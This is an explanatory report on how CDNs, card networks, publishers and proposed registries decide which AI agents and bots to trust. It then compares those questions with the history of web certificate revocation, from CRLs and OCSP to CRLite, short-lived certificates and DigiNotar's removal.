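Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two requirements for agents whose operators apply to add them to Cloudflare's directory. First, the agent must identify itself reliably. It can sign its requests, use a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent, or rely on reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name for an IP address. Second, it must obey robots.txt and keep its request rate reasonable, and Cloudflare must not have seen it attack websites or evade their owners' preferences.

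In August 2025, Cloudflare added a category called signed agents. As Lee explains in *The age of agents*, they mostly take instructions from individual users rather than from one company, and they sign their requests with Web Bot Auth. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browsers Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

Cloudflare's current rules cover bots and agents together, but Cloudflare labels each one "direct" or "intermediary". Only the operator can send requests through a direct bot, while many people can use an intermediary. A shop may trust the company behind an intermediary without trusting all of its users. Cloudflare is therefore experimenting with passing on information about the user behind each request. If this works, a shop could refuse one fraudulent user without blocking the agent's other users.

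Being listed doesn't guarantee access. Cloudflare's default settings used to allow verified bots, but customers on every plan can now set different policies for AI search crawlers, user-directed agents and training crawlers.

Cloudflare removes a service from its list if it breaks the requirements. Its examples of violations include sending traffic that doesn't match the stated purpose, adding IP addresses that other services also use, and leaving security holes unpatched. An operator can also be removed because an attacker has taken over its addresses. Removal is sensible while the attacker is in control, but an honest operator then needs a quick way to get back on the list.

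### The card networks

Mastercard and Visa both announced their schemes for merchants on October 14, 2025. According to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025), Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before letting it pay with the network's tokens. An unregistered agent may still be able to browse a shop, but it can't pay with these tokens.

The developer guide to Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the term "Visa-approved AI agents", so a merchant that relies on the protocol also relies on Visa's judgement. *Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reports that both schemes were handling real purchases by December 2025.

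Both networks build on Web Bot Auth and worked with Cloudflare. A merchant can therefore have its CDN check for Mastercard's agents without writing any code. This is convenient for a small shop, but it also gives a few companies control over several steps between an agent and a sale.

Separate schemes can also divide the market. According to the AP2 documentation, a user's preferred agent might work with only some merchants or payment methods, and small businesses would find it especially hard to support several incompatible systems.

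### Lists of merchants

Agents need protection from dishonest shops too. In *The trust gap in AI commerce*, Jones (2026) describes an investigation by Ask Silver, a British scam-detection service. The service asked ChatGPT to recommend popular bags from Russell and Bromley, a retailer that had gone into administration in January 2026. ChatGPT gave details and prices, but several of the sources it cited were fraudulent sites impersonating the brand. Shoppers who followed such links lost money and exposed their payment details.

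Visa's Agentic Directory lists merchants that Visa has verified. Jones reports that agents using Visa's infrastructure will trade only with merchants in the directory, which makes it an allowlist of shops. Visa also offers a test called Agent Score, but it measures whether a website can handle an agent's checkout, so a well-built fake shop could pass.

The people in Ask Silver's investigation followed the links themselves, so the directory would have protected them only if ChatGPT had checked it before recommending anything. The directory has the same weakness as any allowlist, in that an honest shop Visa hasn't verified loses these agents' business.

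PayPal took a quicker approach and automatically enrolled millions of its existing merchants to sell through AI services. This excludes far fewer honest merchants, but it relies on whatever checks PayPal made when the merchants first joined PayPal.

### Publishers switch their default

Publishers mostly deal with software that reads their pages rather than buys things. Their lists are still useful evidence, because some large publishers have recently switched from a blocklist to an allowlist.

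They usually start with robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. A bot that follows the convention reads this file before it visits other pages. It looks for rules under its own name and, if it finds none, follows the rules for `*`, which means any other bot. Here are the two policies in their simplest form:

```
Blocklist:
    User-agent: GPTBot
    Disallow: /

Allowlist:
    User-agent: Googlebot
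    Allow: /

    User-agent: *
    Disallow: /
```

The slash covers the whole site. The blocklist excludes only GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and the allowlist excludes every bot except Googlebot.

But robots.txt is only a request, which a bot can ignore or never read. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* cites a finding by the company Tollbit that 30% of AI bots' scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 broke explicit robots.txt rules. To enforce its list, a publisher has to make its server or CDN block the bots that the list excludes.

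Blocklists spread quickly after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that 578,000 websites mentioned GPTBot in robots.txt by November. Sites that list bots individually tend to name the famous ones. ClaudeBot, for example, appeared on only 2,382 sites in its first month and about 30,000 four months later.

Blocklists get harder to maintain as the number of bots grows. The analytics company Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most English-language news publishers name only a fraction of them, according to Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. When the publisher People Inc. switched to an allowlist, the number of bot names it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. Its old list had therefore blocked only about 7% of those names, although some of the rest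 may have been harmless.

Reuters and Time made the same switch in spring 2026, and Time allows about 70 bots. Dow Jones switched in May, and *The Wall Street Journal* now allows more than 60, including three OpenAI bots. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company.

Default refusal is still rare. Known Agents examined 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites and found that about 2% now use it. Blocking particular kinds of AI bot is much more common. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* found that 79% of top news sites blocked at least some training bots, but only 14% blocked every AI bot it checked.

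A bot must be more than honest to get onto these lists. Reuters also wants a "fair value exchange", meaning the bot must bring a licence fee or visitors, help the site work, or help it make money. Its head of agency, Alphonse Hardel, told Digiday that the file is an invitation for operators to discuss access. An allowlist therefore gives a publisher something to negotiate with, even if some bots ignore it.

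Blocking bots can also save money. Hardel said the savings from serving fewer bots almost cover the cost of the company that blocks them, and Reuters reported no fall in site traffic. But Reuters had watched its bot traffic for two years before it switched. People Inc. broke all of its email syndication because it forgot that its partners' systems check links before they publish. That block lasted about five minutes because People Inc. noticed it, but an unfamiliar honest agent might stay blocked for much longer.

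These lists favour bots that publishers already depend on, an advantage a new search engine would lack. In a July 2026 sample of 70 large publishers, 60 restricted AI crawlers by name, but all 70 left at least part of their sites open to Googlebot, according to FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies*.

Non-profits can lose access too. Techdirt reported in June that more than 340 local news sites in the US limit access by the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages. Major publishers had earlier restricted the archive because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from its copies, not because of its own conduct.

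### A standard with no central list

Shops often have to choose between blocking an agent and letting it log in with all of its user's permissions. The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, offers options in between. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced it on October 6, 2026, with six partners, including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart.

A company that takes part publishes a file called poppy.json on its website. An agent reads the file to learn how to start a session, how its user can sign in, and whether to use the website, a direct software connection or the company's own agent. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, but it could show a reservation only after the user signs in and require the user's approval for a booking.

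The user normally signs in on the company's page and chooses whether the agent may only view the account or also make changes. According to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), the first draft didn't include more detailed limits, such as a maximum price. The agent keeps its access until the user or the company revokes it.

Each company decides which agents to allow, so the protocol needs no central list. This spreads the power to exclude agents among companies, but an agent's operator may have to persuade them one at a time. *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that retailers already differ on how, or whether, to let shopping agents in.

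Sierra published the first draft of the standard on October 9 and added 35 design partners. By mid-November, version 1.0 was out and there were more than 100 partners, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Every Shopify store publishes the file automatically, and Muse checks for it on every site it visits.

But on November 17, three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury were still publishing files for version 0.4, which is incompatible with version 1.0. An honest agent that supported only the new version couldn't use any of the four. The same can happen with Web Bot Auth when an agent follows only the latest version of the standard.

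### Registries that anyone could run

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (October 2025) proposes a format for sharing lists, called a registry, which is a text file of web addresses that each lead to an operator's public keys. Anyone can publish a registry, and a website can load several. For instance, a university could list research agents, and a trade association could list shopping agents.

The format also helps with agents that share a platform. Amazon's AgentCore Browser runs agents for many customers, and at the time it signed all their requests with one key. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key so a website could refuse one customer without refusing them all. A registry would let websites find those keys.

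The format makes a list easy to share, but somebody still has to decide which agents belong on it. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies and other organisations, could help. In a GLEIF working paper, Griffin and colleagues propose Agent Mandate Credentials, which would link an agent to a verified organisation and show what the agent is authorised to do. GLEIF sells neither bot protection nor card payments, so it has less to gain from favouring particular agents.

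Griffin and colleagues expect many agents to work in groups and exist only briefly. If an outside body had to approve each one, approval might take longer than the task. It would be more practical for that body to verify the company running the agents once and let the company issue their credentials. But this would do little for a person who runs an open-source agent at home and has no company to issue its credentials.

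*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) sets out a more complete registry. Xu works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. An operator registers its agent with one of several registrars. The registrar checks that the operator controls the agent, then a "root platform" verifies the submission and publishes a signed record, which other services can copy and search. Many organisations can therefore accept applications, but the root platform can reject an agent that a registrar has accepted. Xu lists coordination between several root platforms as unfinished work.

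Governments have so far played a smaller part in these lists than companies have. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. The agency argues that existing principles such as accountability still apply but need translating into practice, which leaves open who should run a registry.

### The gatekeeper objection

A company that decides which agents are trustworthy can profit from doing so. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* makes this argument about Cloudflare. It praises the signature standard but objects that Cloudflare vets the agents, checks their signatures and sells websites the tools for acting on the results. Careful vetting makes those tools more valuable. As more websites use them, operators have more reason to seek Cloudflare's approval, and alternatives become less attractive.

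Cloudflare also has a direct conflict of interest. It sells a remote browser called Browser Rendering, which it placed in its own signed-agent category. Browserbase and Anchor Browser sell similar products, so Cloudflare is judging its competitors. But it included both in the first group of signed agents, which counts against any suspicion that it used the list to shut them out.

Small operators have had more reason to complain. Cloudflare's earlier *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that it would show up in Cloudflare's sampled data. An agent that shops for one household wouldn't send that many. The current rules don't mention this minimum. Agent Community also complained that Cloudflare delisted agents when their traffic dropped off and relisted them when it returned, which would be a problem for an agent that people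 use only at Christmas.

But Cloudflare also has better evidence, because it sees how an agent behaves across many websites, while a neutral directory may have only the operator's application and a few complaints.

Cloudflare answers the objection by arguing that registries can coexist. It predicts that websites will use third-party registries and keep their settings when they change CDNs. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS likewise expects no single protocol to win.

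Several registries could help a lot. Take the shop from the earlier worked example, whose allowlist refused 40% of good agents and admitted 2% of bad ones. Suppose it adds a second registry with the same error rates, and the two make their mistakes independently. At 2% fraud, the costs per 10,000 arrivals would be:

| Rule | Good agents refused | Bad agents admitted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One registry | 40% | 2% | $20,400 |
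| Either registry is enough | 16% | 3.96% | $9,424 |
| Both registries must list the agent | 64% | 0.04% | $31,376 |

Accepting a listing in either registry cuts the cost by more than half and makes the allowlist cheaper than the $12,245 blocklist. Real registries would probably list many of the same large operators and miss many of the same small ones, so the saving would be smaller.

The shop gets this benefit only if somebody loads the second registry, and most small shops are unlikely to do that themselves. Cloudflare introduced a service that manages robots.txt for its customers because many sites had no time to create or maintain their own. A shop owner without time to maintain that short text file won't have time to compare registries of agents.

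CDNs, shopping platforms and payment companies will choose the default for many sites. Shopify's stores and PayPal's merchants didn't have to do anything to start accepting agents. These defaults favoured access, which probably helped small shops, but the same companies could make them stricter just as easily. *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) similarly argues that most users will accept the recommended permission settings, so whoever recommends them effectively sets the standard.

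Suppose 90 of every 100 shops keep their CDN's default list, and the other 10 also accept an independent registry. An operator that appears only in the independent registry can reach just those 10 shops. Registries can technically coexist, but whoever controls the default list still decides which agents can reach the shops that never change their settings. Large companies such as Reuters can write their own rules. CDNs would help everyone else by accepting several independent registries by default.

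### Notice and appeal

An operator that loses its place on a widely used list needs to know why and how to get back. Cloudflare's published rules offer limited help. An applicant can follow its submission in the dashboard, but if Cloudflare rejects it, the applicant has to ask Cloudflare Support for the reason. The rules give examples of breaches that lead to removal, but they don't commit Cloudflare to warning the operator first or answering complaints by a deadline, and they don't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. The voluntary guidelines for email blocklists do set a deadline for answering removal requests.

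Cloudflare has a reason not to reveal exactly how it detected abuse, because that would help the next abuser avoid detection. But this reason hardly applies to the identification test. Telling an operator that its signature is invalid lets it fix the signature and gives a fraudster little help. Cloudflare could show identification failures in the dashboard and give only a general reason when it suspects abuse.

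Card networks decide which agents to trust largely under terms that merchants and users may never see. Fourez explains how Mastercard admits agents but not how it removes them or handles appeals. Removal from a payment programme could be more serious than removal from a list of bots, because an agent that can't pay can't complete its user's purchase.

Publishers don't need to offer appeals, because they are choosing business partners. An operator that can't offer money or visitors has little to bargain with, even if its agent is honest. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, a user who wants an agent readmitted can at least complain to the company as a customer.

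Even a successful appeal may not take effect immediately, because websites may still be using an old copy of the registry, as mail servers do with blocklists. A dishonest operator benefits from the same delay, since those websites will keep admitting it after the registry has removed it.

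## Why revoking web certificates often did not work

When a certificate authority (CA) revokes a website's certificate, browsers keep accepting it until they receive notice of the revocation. Websites using an old copy of an agent registry have the same problem, but browsers have had it for much longer and on a far larger scale.

A certificate links a domain name to a public key. Before signing one, the certificate authority (CA) checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to put a particular file on the site. When Ana opens shop.example, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Her browser then checks the CA's signature, the domain name and the expiry date.

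Suppose a thief copies the shop's private key. The certificate is public, so the thief can impersonate the shop to anyone whose internet traffic they can redirect. The shop can switch to a new key and a new certificate, but the thief can keep using the old ones until the old certificate expires, which in 2014 could take years. The shop therefore asks the CA to revoke the old certificate.

APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that a certificate authority (CA) revokes a certificate by adding an entry to a signed list, without altering the certificate itself. A browser that doesn't know about the entry therefore can't tell a revoked certificate from a good one. CAs must never delete the entry later, because the certificate would become valid again.

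### Downloading a list or asking the CA

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a file that lists the serial number of each revoked certificate, when it was revoked and sometimes why. A certificate normally includes the address of its CRL, so a browser can download the file and look for the certificate's number.

Certificate revocation lists (CRLs) can be large. For *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) downloaded 2,800 CRLs every day for six months. Half of the lists were under 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. To check the median certificate, a browser had to download 51 KB, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB. A certificate authority can split its list into smaller ones. GoDaddy had 322, but checking one of its certificates still meant downloading more than 1 MB on average.

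A browser can keep a copy of a certificate revocation list, but 95% of these lists expired within 24 hours. Certificate authorities would save bandwidth if they let browsers keep copies for longer, but browsers would then take longer to notice a revocation. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites Cloudflare's estimate that a wave of revocations in 2014 added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

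The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check a single certificate instead of downloading the list. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA, which returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange usually takes less than 1 KB. The browser can reuse the response for several days, but it may miss a revocation during that time.

OCSP slowed browsing because the browser had to wait for the CA before loading the page. The median check took about 300 milliseconds and the mean was nearly a second, according to ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by Adam Langley, who worked on Google Chrome. A later measurement for Firefox, in Mozilla's *CRLite*, put the median at 100 milliseconds.

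OCSP also harms privacy, because each request reveals to the CA which site somebody at a particular IP address is visiting. Browsers usually send these requests unencrypted, so anyone watching the connection learns this too.

### How a thief gets past the check

If the CA doesn't respond, the browser can either connect anyway (fail open) or refuse to connect (fail closed). Langley calls these soft-fail and hard-fail. In *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), he routed browsers' traffic through a program that allowed encrypted connections but returned an error for every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 only removed a mark it normally showed for certificates with stricter identity checks. Chrome displayed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore.

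A thief can cause the same error on purpose. Suppose the shop has revoked its old certificate, and the thief from the earlier example then sets up a free Wi-Fi network in a café.

1. Ana joins the network and opens shop.example. The thief's computer responds with the old certificate and uses the stolen key to prove that it is the shop.
2. Ana's browser sends an OCSP request to the CA. The request has to go through the thief's network, and the thief blocks it.
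3. The browser gets no response, fails open, and displays the fake shop as secure.

The thief must control Ana's connection to impersonate the shop, and with that control the thief can also block the check. Langley compared these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because they may work 99% of the time but fail during an attack.

Some CAs disagreed. In *Certificate lifetimes*, a 2017 discussion on an industry mailing list, Kirk Hall asked browser makers to turn the checks back on and to keep accepting certificates when a check got no response. He argued that users would be much safer if 90% of checks got a response. He would be right if the other 10% failed at random, but an attacker who controls the connection can make their victims' checks fail.

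Hall's argument is stronger when the attacker controls only the traffic near the shop's server, because then the attacker can't block Ana's request to the CA. Langley replies in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that such an attacker can also pass a CA's test of who controls the domain, and so can get a new certificate. If the shop has that one revoked, the attacker can go to another CA.

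Langley accepts that revocation checks that fail open are useful for signed programs. An attacker can email someone a malicious program without controlling that person's internet connection, so the check will usually get through. A shop that checks an AI agent's credential is in much the same position. The agent contacts the shop from elsewhere on the internet, so it normally can't block traffic between the shop and the credential's issuer. Checks that fail open should therefore stop more fraud for shops than they did for browsers, though a fraudster could still wait for an outage or cause one by flooding the issuer's server with requests.

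### Why browsers didn't fail closed

Failing closed would have stopped the café attack, but it would also have blocked many legitimate websites. On hotel Wi-Fi, for example, guests often have to log in on an encrypted page before they can reach the rest of the internet, including the CA. If the browser must first check that page's certificate with the CA, they can never log in.

An outage at a CA would be much worse. Langley imagined Verisign, then a large CA, losing its revocation database and taking six hours to rebuild it. If browsers failed closed, large parts of the encrypted web would be down until then, and some sites might give up encryption altogether. Attackers would also have a reason to flood CAs' servers, because disabling one service could take down thousands of websites.

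Even a low error rate would affect many people. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at its peak in 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). If 0.1% had gone unanswered, 340 million checks a month would have failed.

Liu and colleagues still favoured failing closed. They argued that it would warn users of a real risk and pressure CAs with unreliable servers, and that CAs could use CDNs to withstand floods of traffic. This is a reasonable answer to outages, but it doesn't help the hotel guest. If only one browser failed closed, its maker would also look bad, because its users would see errors on pages that loaded normally in other browsers.

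In 2015, browsers often didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. Liu and colleagues tried 244 certificate set-ups on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. None of the mobile browsers they tested checked for revocation, and no desktop browser did everything it should have by default. Internet Explorer 11 came closest, refusing a website's own certificate when it couldn't get the revocation status, but it still ignored some failures higher up the chain of CAs.

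### Stapling

With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the signed response from the CA and sends it to the browser along with its certificate. This removes most of the delay, and the CA no longer learns who is visiting the site.

But few websites used stapling. In a scan from March 2015, Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates were hosted solely on servers that supported it. The true figure was probably a little higher, because some servers attach a response only after they have had time to fetch one. Browser support was patchy too. The standard Android browser and Chrome on Android requested stapled responses and then ignored them, even when the status was "revoked".

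Stapling also doesn't stop the café attack by itself. The thief can leave the response out, and the browser then falls back on the check the thief is blocking. The thief can also save a "good" response from before the revocation and keep using it until it expires, usually a few days later.

OCSP Must-Staple was meant to prevent the first trick. It is a marker in the certificate that requires the website to include a response, so a browser that supports it can fail closed, refusing the certificate if the response is missing. This works only for websites that have requested the marker, and very few did. Let's Encrypt reported that only a very small percentage of its customers requested it, and it stopped accepting requests in May 2025.

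### Heartbleed

Even a perfect check only helps if website owners revoke certificates when they should. Many had reason to in 2014 because of the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, software that many websites used for encryption. An attacker could send a server a tiny message while claiming that it was up to 64 KB long, and the server would return that much of its memory, which might include its private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these messages, so owners couldn't tell whether anyone had stolen their key.

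The bug became public on April 7, 2014. Owners of affected websites had to update OpenSSL, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, measured how many sites among the million most popular domains had done so about three weeks later.

| Step | Share of affected certificates by April 30 |
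|---|---|
| Owner fixed the bug on the servers | About 90% |
| Owner replaced the certificate | About 27% |
| Owner revoked the old certificate | Under 13% |

Most owners therefore stopped further theft but left any stolen keys usable. Even among owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, 60% didn't revoke the old one. Of those replacements, 4.1% used the same key, so they gave no protection against a thief who already had it.

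The response also faded quickly. The number of domains revoking certificates each day rose as much as 40-fold, but it was nearly back to normal by April 28. It dropped every weekend. The delay came from waiting for people, either at the websites or at the CAs. The CAs' systems were not the cause, because 95% of the CRLs that Zhang and colleagues downloaded were less than a day old.

The researchers asked a few administrators for their reasons, and seven replied. Some thought their sites weren't sensitive enough to bother. Others believed they were safe because they had fixed the bug soon after the announcement, although the bug had existed for two years by then. Seven replies are too few to show how common these views were, but the second is an easy mistake to make.

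These figures count keys that someone could have stolen, not confirmed thefts. Zhang and colleagues cite a parallel study that searched old network records and found no sign that anyone used the bug before it was announced. But the risk lasted for years, because about 20% of the certificates that were replaced but not revoked remained valid for at least two more years, and a few until 2020.

Liu and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which website owners rarely revoke certificates because browsers rarely check for revocation, and browser makers see no point in checking because so few certificates are revoked.

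### Sending the list in advance

In 2012, Langley announced that Chrome would stop making most online checks. Google would instead compile a list of important revocations, called a CRLSet, and send it to every copy of Chrome through the browser's update system. This makes the café attack much harder, because Ana's browser would probably have received the list before she arrived. To prevent that, the thief would have to block her updates continuously from the moment of revocation.

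CRLSets are weak because they contain so few revoked certificates. Liu and colleagues found only 0.35% of all revoked certificates in them. Coverage was better for the 1,000 most popular domains, but CRLSets still contained only 41 of their 392 revoked certificates (10.5%).

In *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley explained that Google mainly wanted the list as a way to react quickly to emergencies, such as the 2011 break-in at the CA DigiNotar, and he had never claimed that it was complete. He had also hoped to include every security-related revocation and leave out administrative ones, such as a company replacing a certificate for convenience. But CAs' lists rarely make that distinction. Even among revocations prompted by Heartbleed, Zhang and colleagues found that only 1.18% gave a compromised key as the reason.

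Chrome's coverage of the most serious cases has since improved. Schanck reports that Google added revocations for compromised keys in 2024, and that Chrome should block those certificates within 24 to 48 hours. But according to Mozilla, recent CRLSets hold only about 35,000 of 4 million revocations. A certificate may also be missing from the list if its owner doesn't admit that the key was stolen.

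Langley also considered sending browsers a complete list of revoked certificates. He estimated that it would have taken 39 MB in 2014 and about 300 MB five years later, and he doubted that the benefit justified such a large download, especially on phones. *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed a much more compact format. Mozilla built it, but by mid-2024 the main file had grown to 18 MB, with daily updates of 800 KB. Mozilla considered these downloads too large to turn it on for everyone.

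### How CRLite fits every certificate into a small file

Schanck solved the size problem with a format he calls a clubcard. The file contains strings of bits rather than a list of serial numbers, and Firefox can calculate from them whether a certificate is revoked.

This relies on Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates CAs issue. The logs give Mozilla a list of nearly every valid certificate, so it can find the ones a rough method would get wrong and fix those errors before sending out the file.

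Take a set of 1 million certificates, of which 10,000 are revoked. The method has two stages.

1. A formula uses a certificate's issuer and serial number to select some positions in a string of bits. Mozilla's software sets the bits so that the selected ones add up to an even number for every revoked certificate. For a valid certificate, the total is even about half the time, by chance. With six such strings, a valid certificate has a 1 in 64 chance of getting six even totals. This happens to about 15,500 of the 990,000 valid certificates.
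2. Mozilla's software finds those 15,500 and builds a seventh string. It gives an even total for each of the 10,000 revoked certificates and an odd total for each of the 15,500 valid ones.

Firefox treats a certificate as revoked only if all seven totals are even. The result is correct for every certificate in the set.

Each of the first six strings needs about one bit for each of the 10,000 revoked certificates, or 60,000 bits altogether. The seventh needs about one bit for each of the 25,500 certificates it has to separate, which brings the total to 85,500 bits, or 10.7 KB. When Schanck tested sets of this size, the files averaged 11.1 KB. An ordinary CRL with 10,000 entries would take about 380 KB, at the 38 bytes per entry that Liu and colleagues measured.

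Schanck saves more space by handling each CA's certificates separately, because some CAs revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others. If a CA has revoked nothing, its certificates take up no space in the strings. On October 31, 2024, a 7.0 MB file covered 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones, which is about 6.4 bits per revoked certificate.

Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137. They now download about 300 KB a day on average, half as much as Chrome's users download for CRLSets. The check happens on the user's computer, so it reveals nothing to the CA and the thief in the café can't block it. CRLite also made secure connections faster to set up. As it took over 80% of checks, the median setup time fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

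CRLite still has some gaps. In tests with an early-release version of Firefox, it handled 93% of checks. Most of the rest involved certificates that weren't in the downloaded files, probably because they were new or came from private CAs. Firefox updates its data every 12 hours, so a thief may also have several hours before the browser receives a revocation. A sudden mass revocation could also make the files much larger.

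CRLite shows that browsers can check every revocation, at least on desktop computers. It also shows that a browser can avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed in most cases by fetching revocation data in advance. Shops that check AI agents could likewise download a list of revoked credentials ahead of time, if they could also get a full list of valid credentials or accept a larger file.

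CAs are meanwhile dropping OCSP, which Mozilla reports they no longer have to support. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, mainly to protect privacy, and now publishes only CRLs. After some customers asked for more time, Google Trust Services set May 1, 2026 as the date for removing its own support (*October 2025*, 2025).

### Certificates that expire sooner

In 2011, Langley suggested the simpler solution of making certificates last only a few days, so that a CA could cut off a website by not renewing its certificate. Browsers already refuse expired certificates, and the thief in the café can't block this check because it needs only a clock.

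The industry is moving in this direction, though more slowly. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set rules for certificates, voted to reduce their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) recorded 25 votes in favour from the 30 CAs that took part. The dates in the table come from Richard Hicks, who tracks the changes on his website. The calculations in the last two columns assume that a theft is equally likely at any point in a certificate's life and that the owner replaces each certificate when it expires.

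| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft | Certificates needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 1 |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 2 |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 4 |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 8 |
| Let's Encrypt's six-day option | 160 hours | 80 hours | 55 |

A thief with a 47-day certificate can still have weeks to misuse it, so these certificates will still need revocation. Shorter lifetimes also help CRLite, because Mozilla can drop a revoked certificate from its files once the certificate expires.

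A CA doesn't have to provide a way to revoke a six-day certificate. Industry rules exempt short-lived certificates, which are those lasting at most seven days if issued since March 15, 2026, as a Let's Encrypt forum thread, *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"*, explains. Let's Encrypt offers six-day certificates to everyone but doesn't plan to make them the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

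### What short lifetimes can't do

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key only if the owner also changes the key. Certificates are public, so if the owner renews with the same key, the thief can download the new certificate and keep using the stolen key. Before Heartbleed, as many as 53% of replacement certificates in Zhang and colleagues' data used the old key. An owner who doesn't know about a theft has no particular reason to change keys, so websites should change keys automatically at every renewal.

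Expiry is also too slow for an emergency. An attacker who steals the key to a six-day certificate on its first day can impersonate a shop for most of a week, long enough to collect a lot of card numbers. If the attacker still controls the website, they may be able to renew the certificate too.

As certificate lifetimes shrink, CAs decide who stays online when they renew certificates. With a 398-day certificate, a website had to satisfy its CA about once a year. By 2029 it will have to do so at least eight times a year, and the CA will also have to confirm more often that the owner controls the domain. Wilson (2025) explains in *Voting Period Begins* that CAs will eventually be able to reuse a confirmation for only 10 days, down from 398. Let's Encrypt will cut this to seven hours in February 2028, according to Linuxiac's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days by 2028*.

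A certificate revocation list is a blocklist, because browsers accept any certificate that isn't on it. Short-lived certificates work more like an allowlist, because a website's certificate soon expires unless its certificate authority keeps renewing it. A stolen key then stops working even if nobody notices the theft, provided the owner has changed keys. But an honest website also goes offline if its renewal fails.

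A CA outage can therefore shut out honest websites. Langley thought a six-hour outage wouldn't matter with certificates that last a few days, and that only an outage lasting days would. This depends on how early websites renew. A website that replaces its six-day certificate halfway through, with 80 hours left, can survive an outage of just over three days. If it waits until the last six hours, Langley's imaginary Verisign outage could take it offline. A website that renews a 47-day certificate with a third of the time left has almost 16 days to wait for the CA or switch to another.

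Automatic renewal makes most of this manageable, but not every website has it. With 47-day certificates, an owner who renews by hand has eight deadlines a year instead of one, and missing any of them can take the website offline. The Taiwanese CA TWCA abstained from the vote on 47-day certificates partly because some owners can't automate renewal. In a statement reproduced in Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, it warned that these owners might give up encryption, because browsers show a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for an expired certificate. It also doubted that reducing the limit from 100 days to 47 would add enough security to justify the risk.

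## Removing an issuer, and mass revocation

A certificate authority (CA) can revoke a website's certificate, but someone else has to act when the CA itself fails. The makers of browsers and operating systems each keep a root store, which is an allowlist of the issuers they trust. If a browser maker removes a CA from its root store, every certificate from that CA can stop working, including those of honest websites.

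### DigiNotar: removal within days

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that served companies and the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's investigation for the government, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011 and issued the first fraudulent certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19 and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but missed one for Google's websites. In August, an attacker used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

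Investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates but couldn't rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's CAs, and somebody had tampered with the logs on them. The intruder might also have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. As a result, nobody could write a reliable blocklist.

Microsoft acted against DigiNotar on August 29, and Mozilla removed it the same week. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that DigiNotar had known about the break-in for six weeks without telling Mozilla, that the number of fraudulent certificates was unknown, and that attackers were already using them. Mozilla kept Comodo, another certificate authority that issued fraudulent certificates that year, because it had reported and contained the problem immediately.

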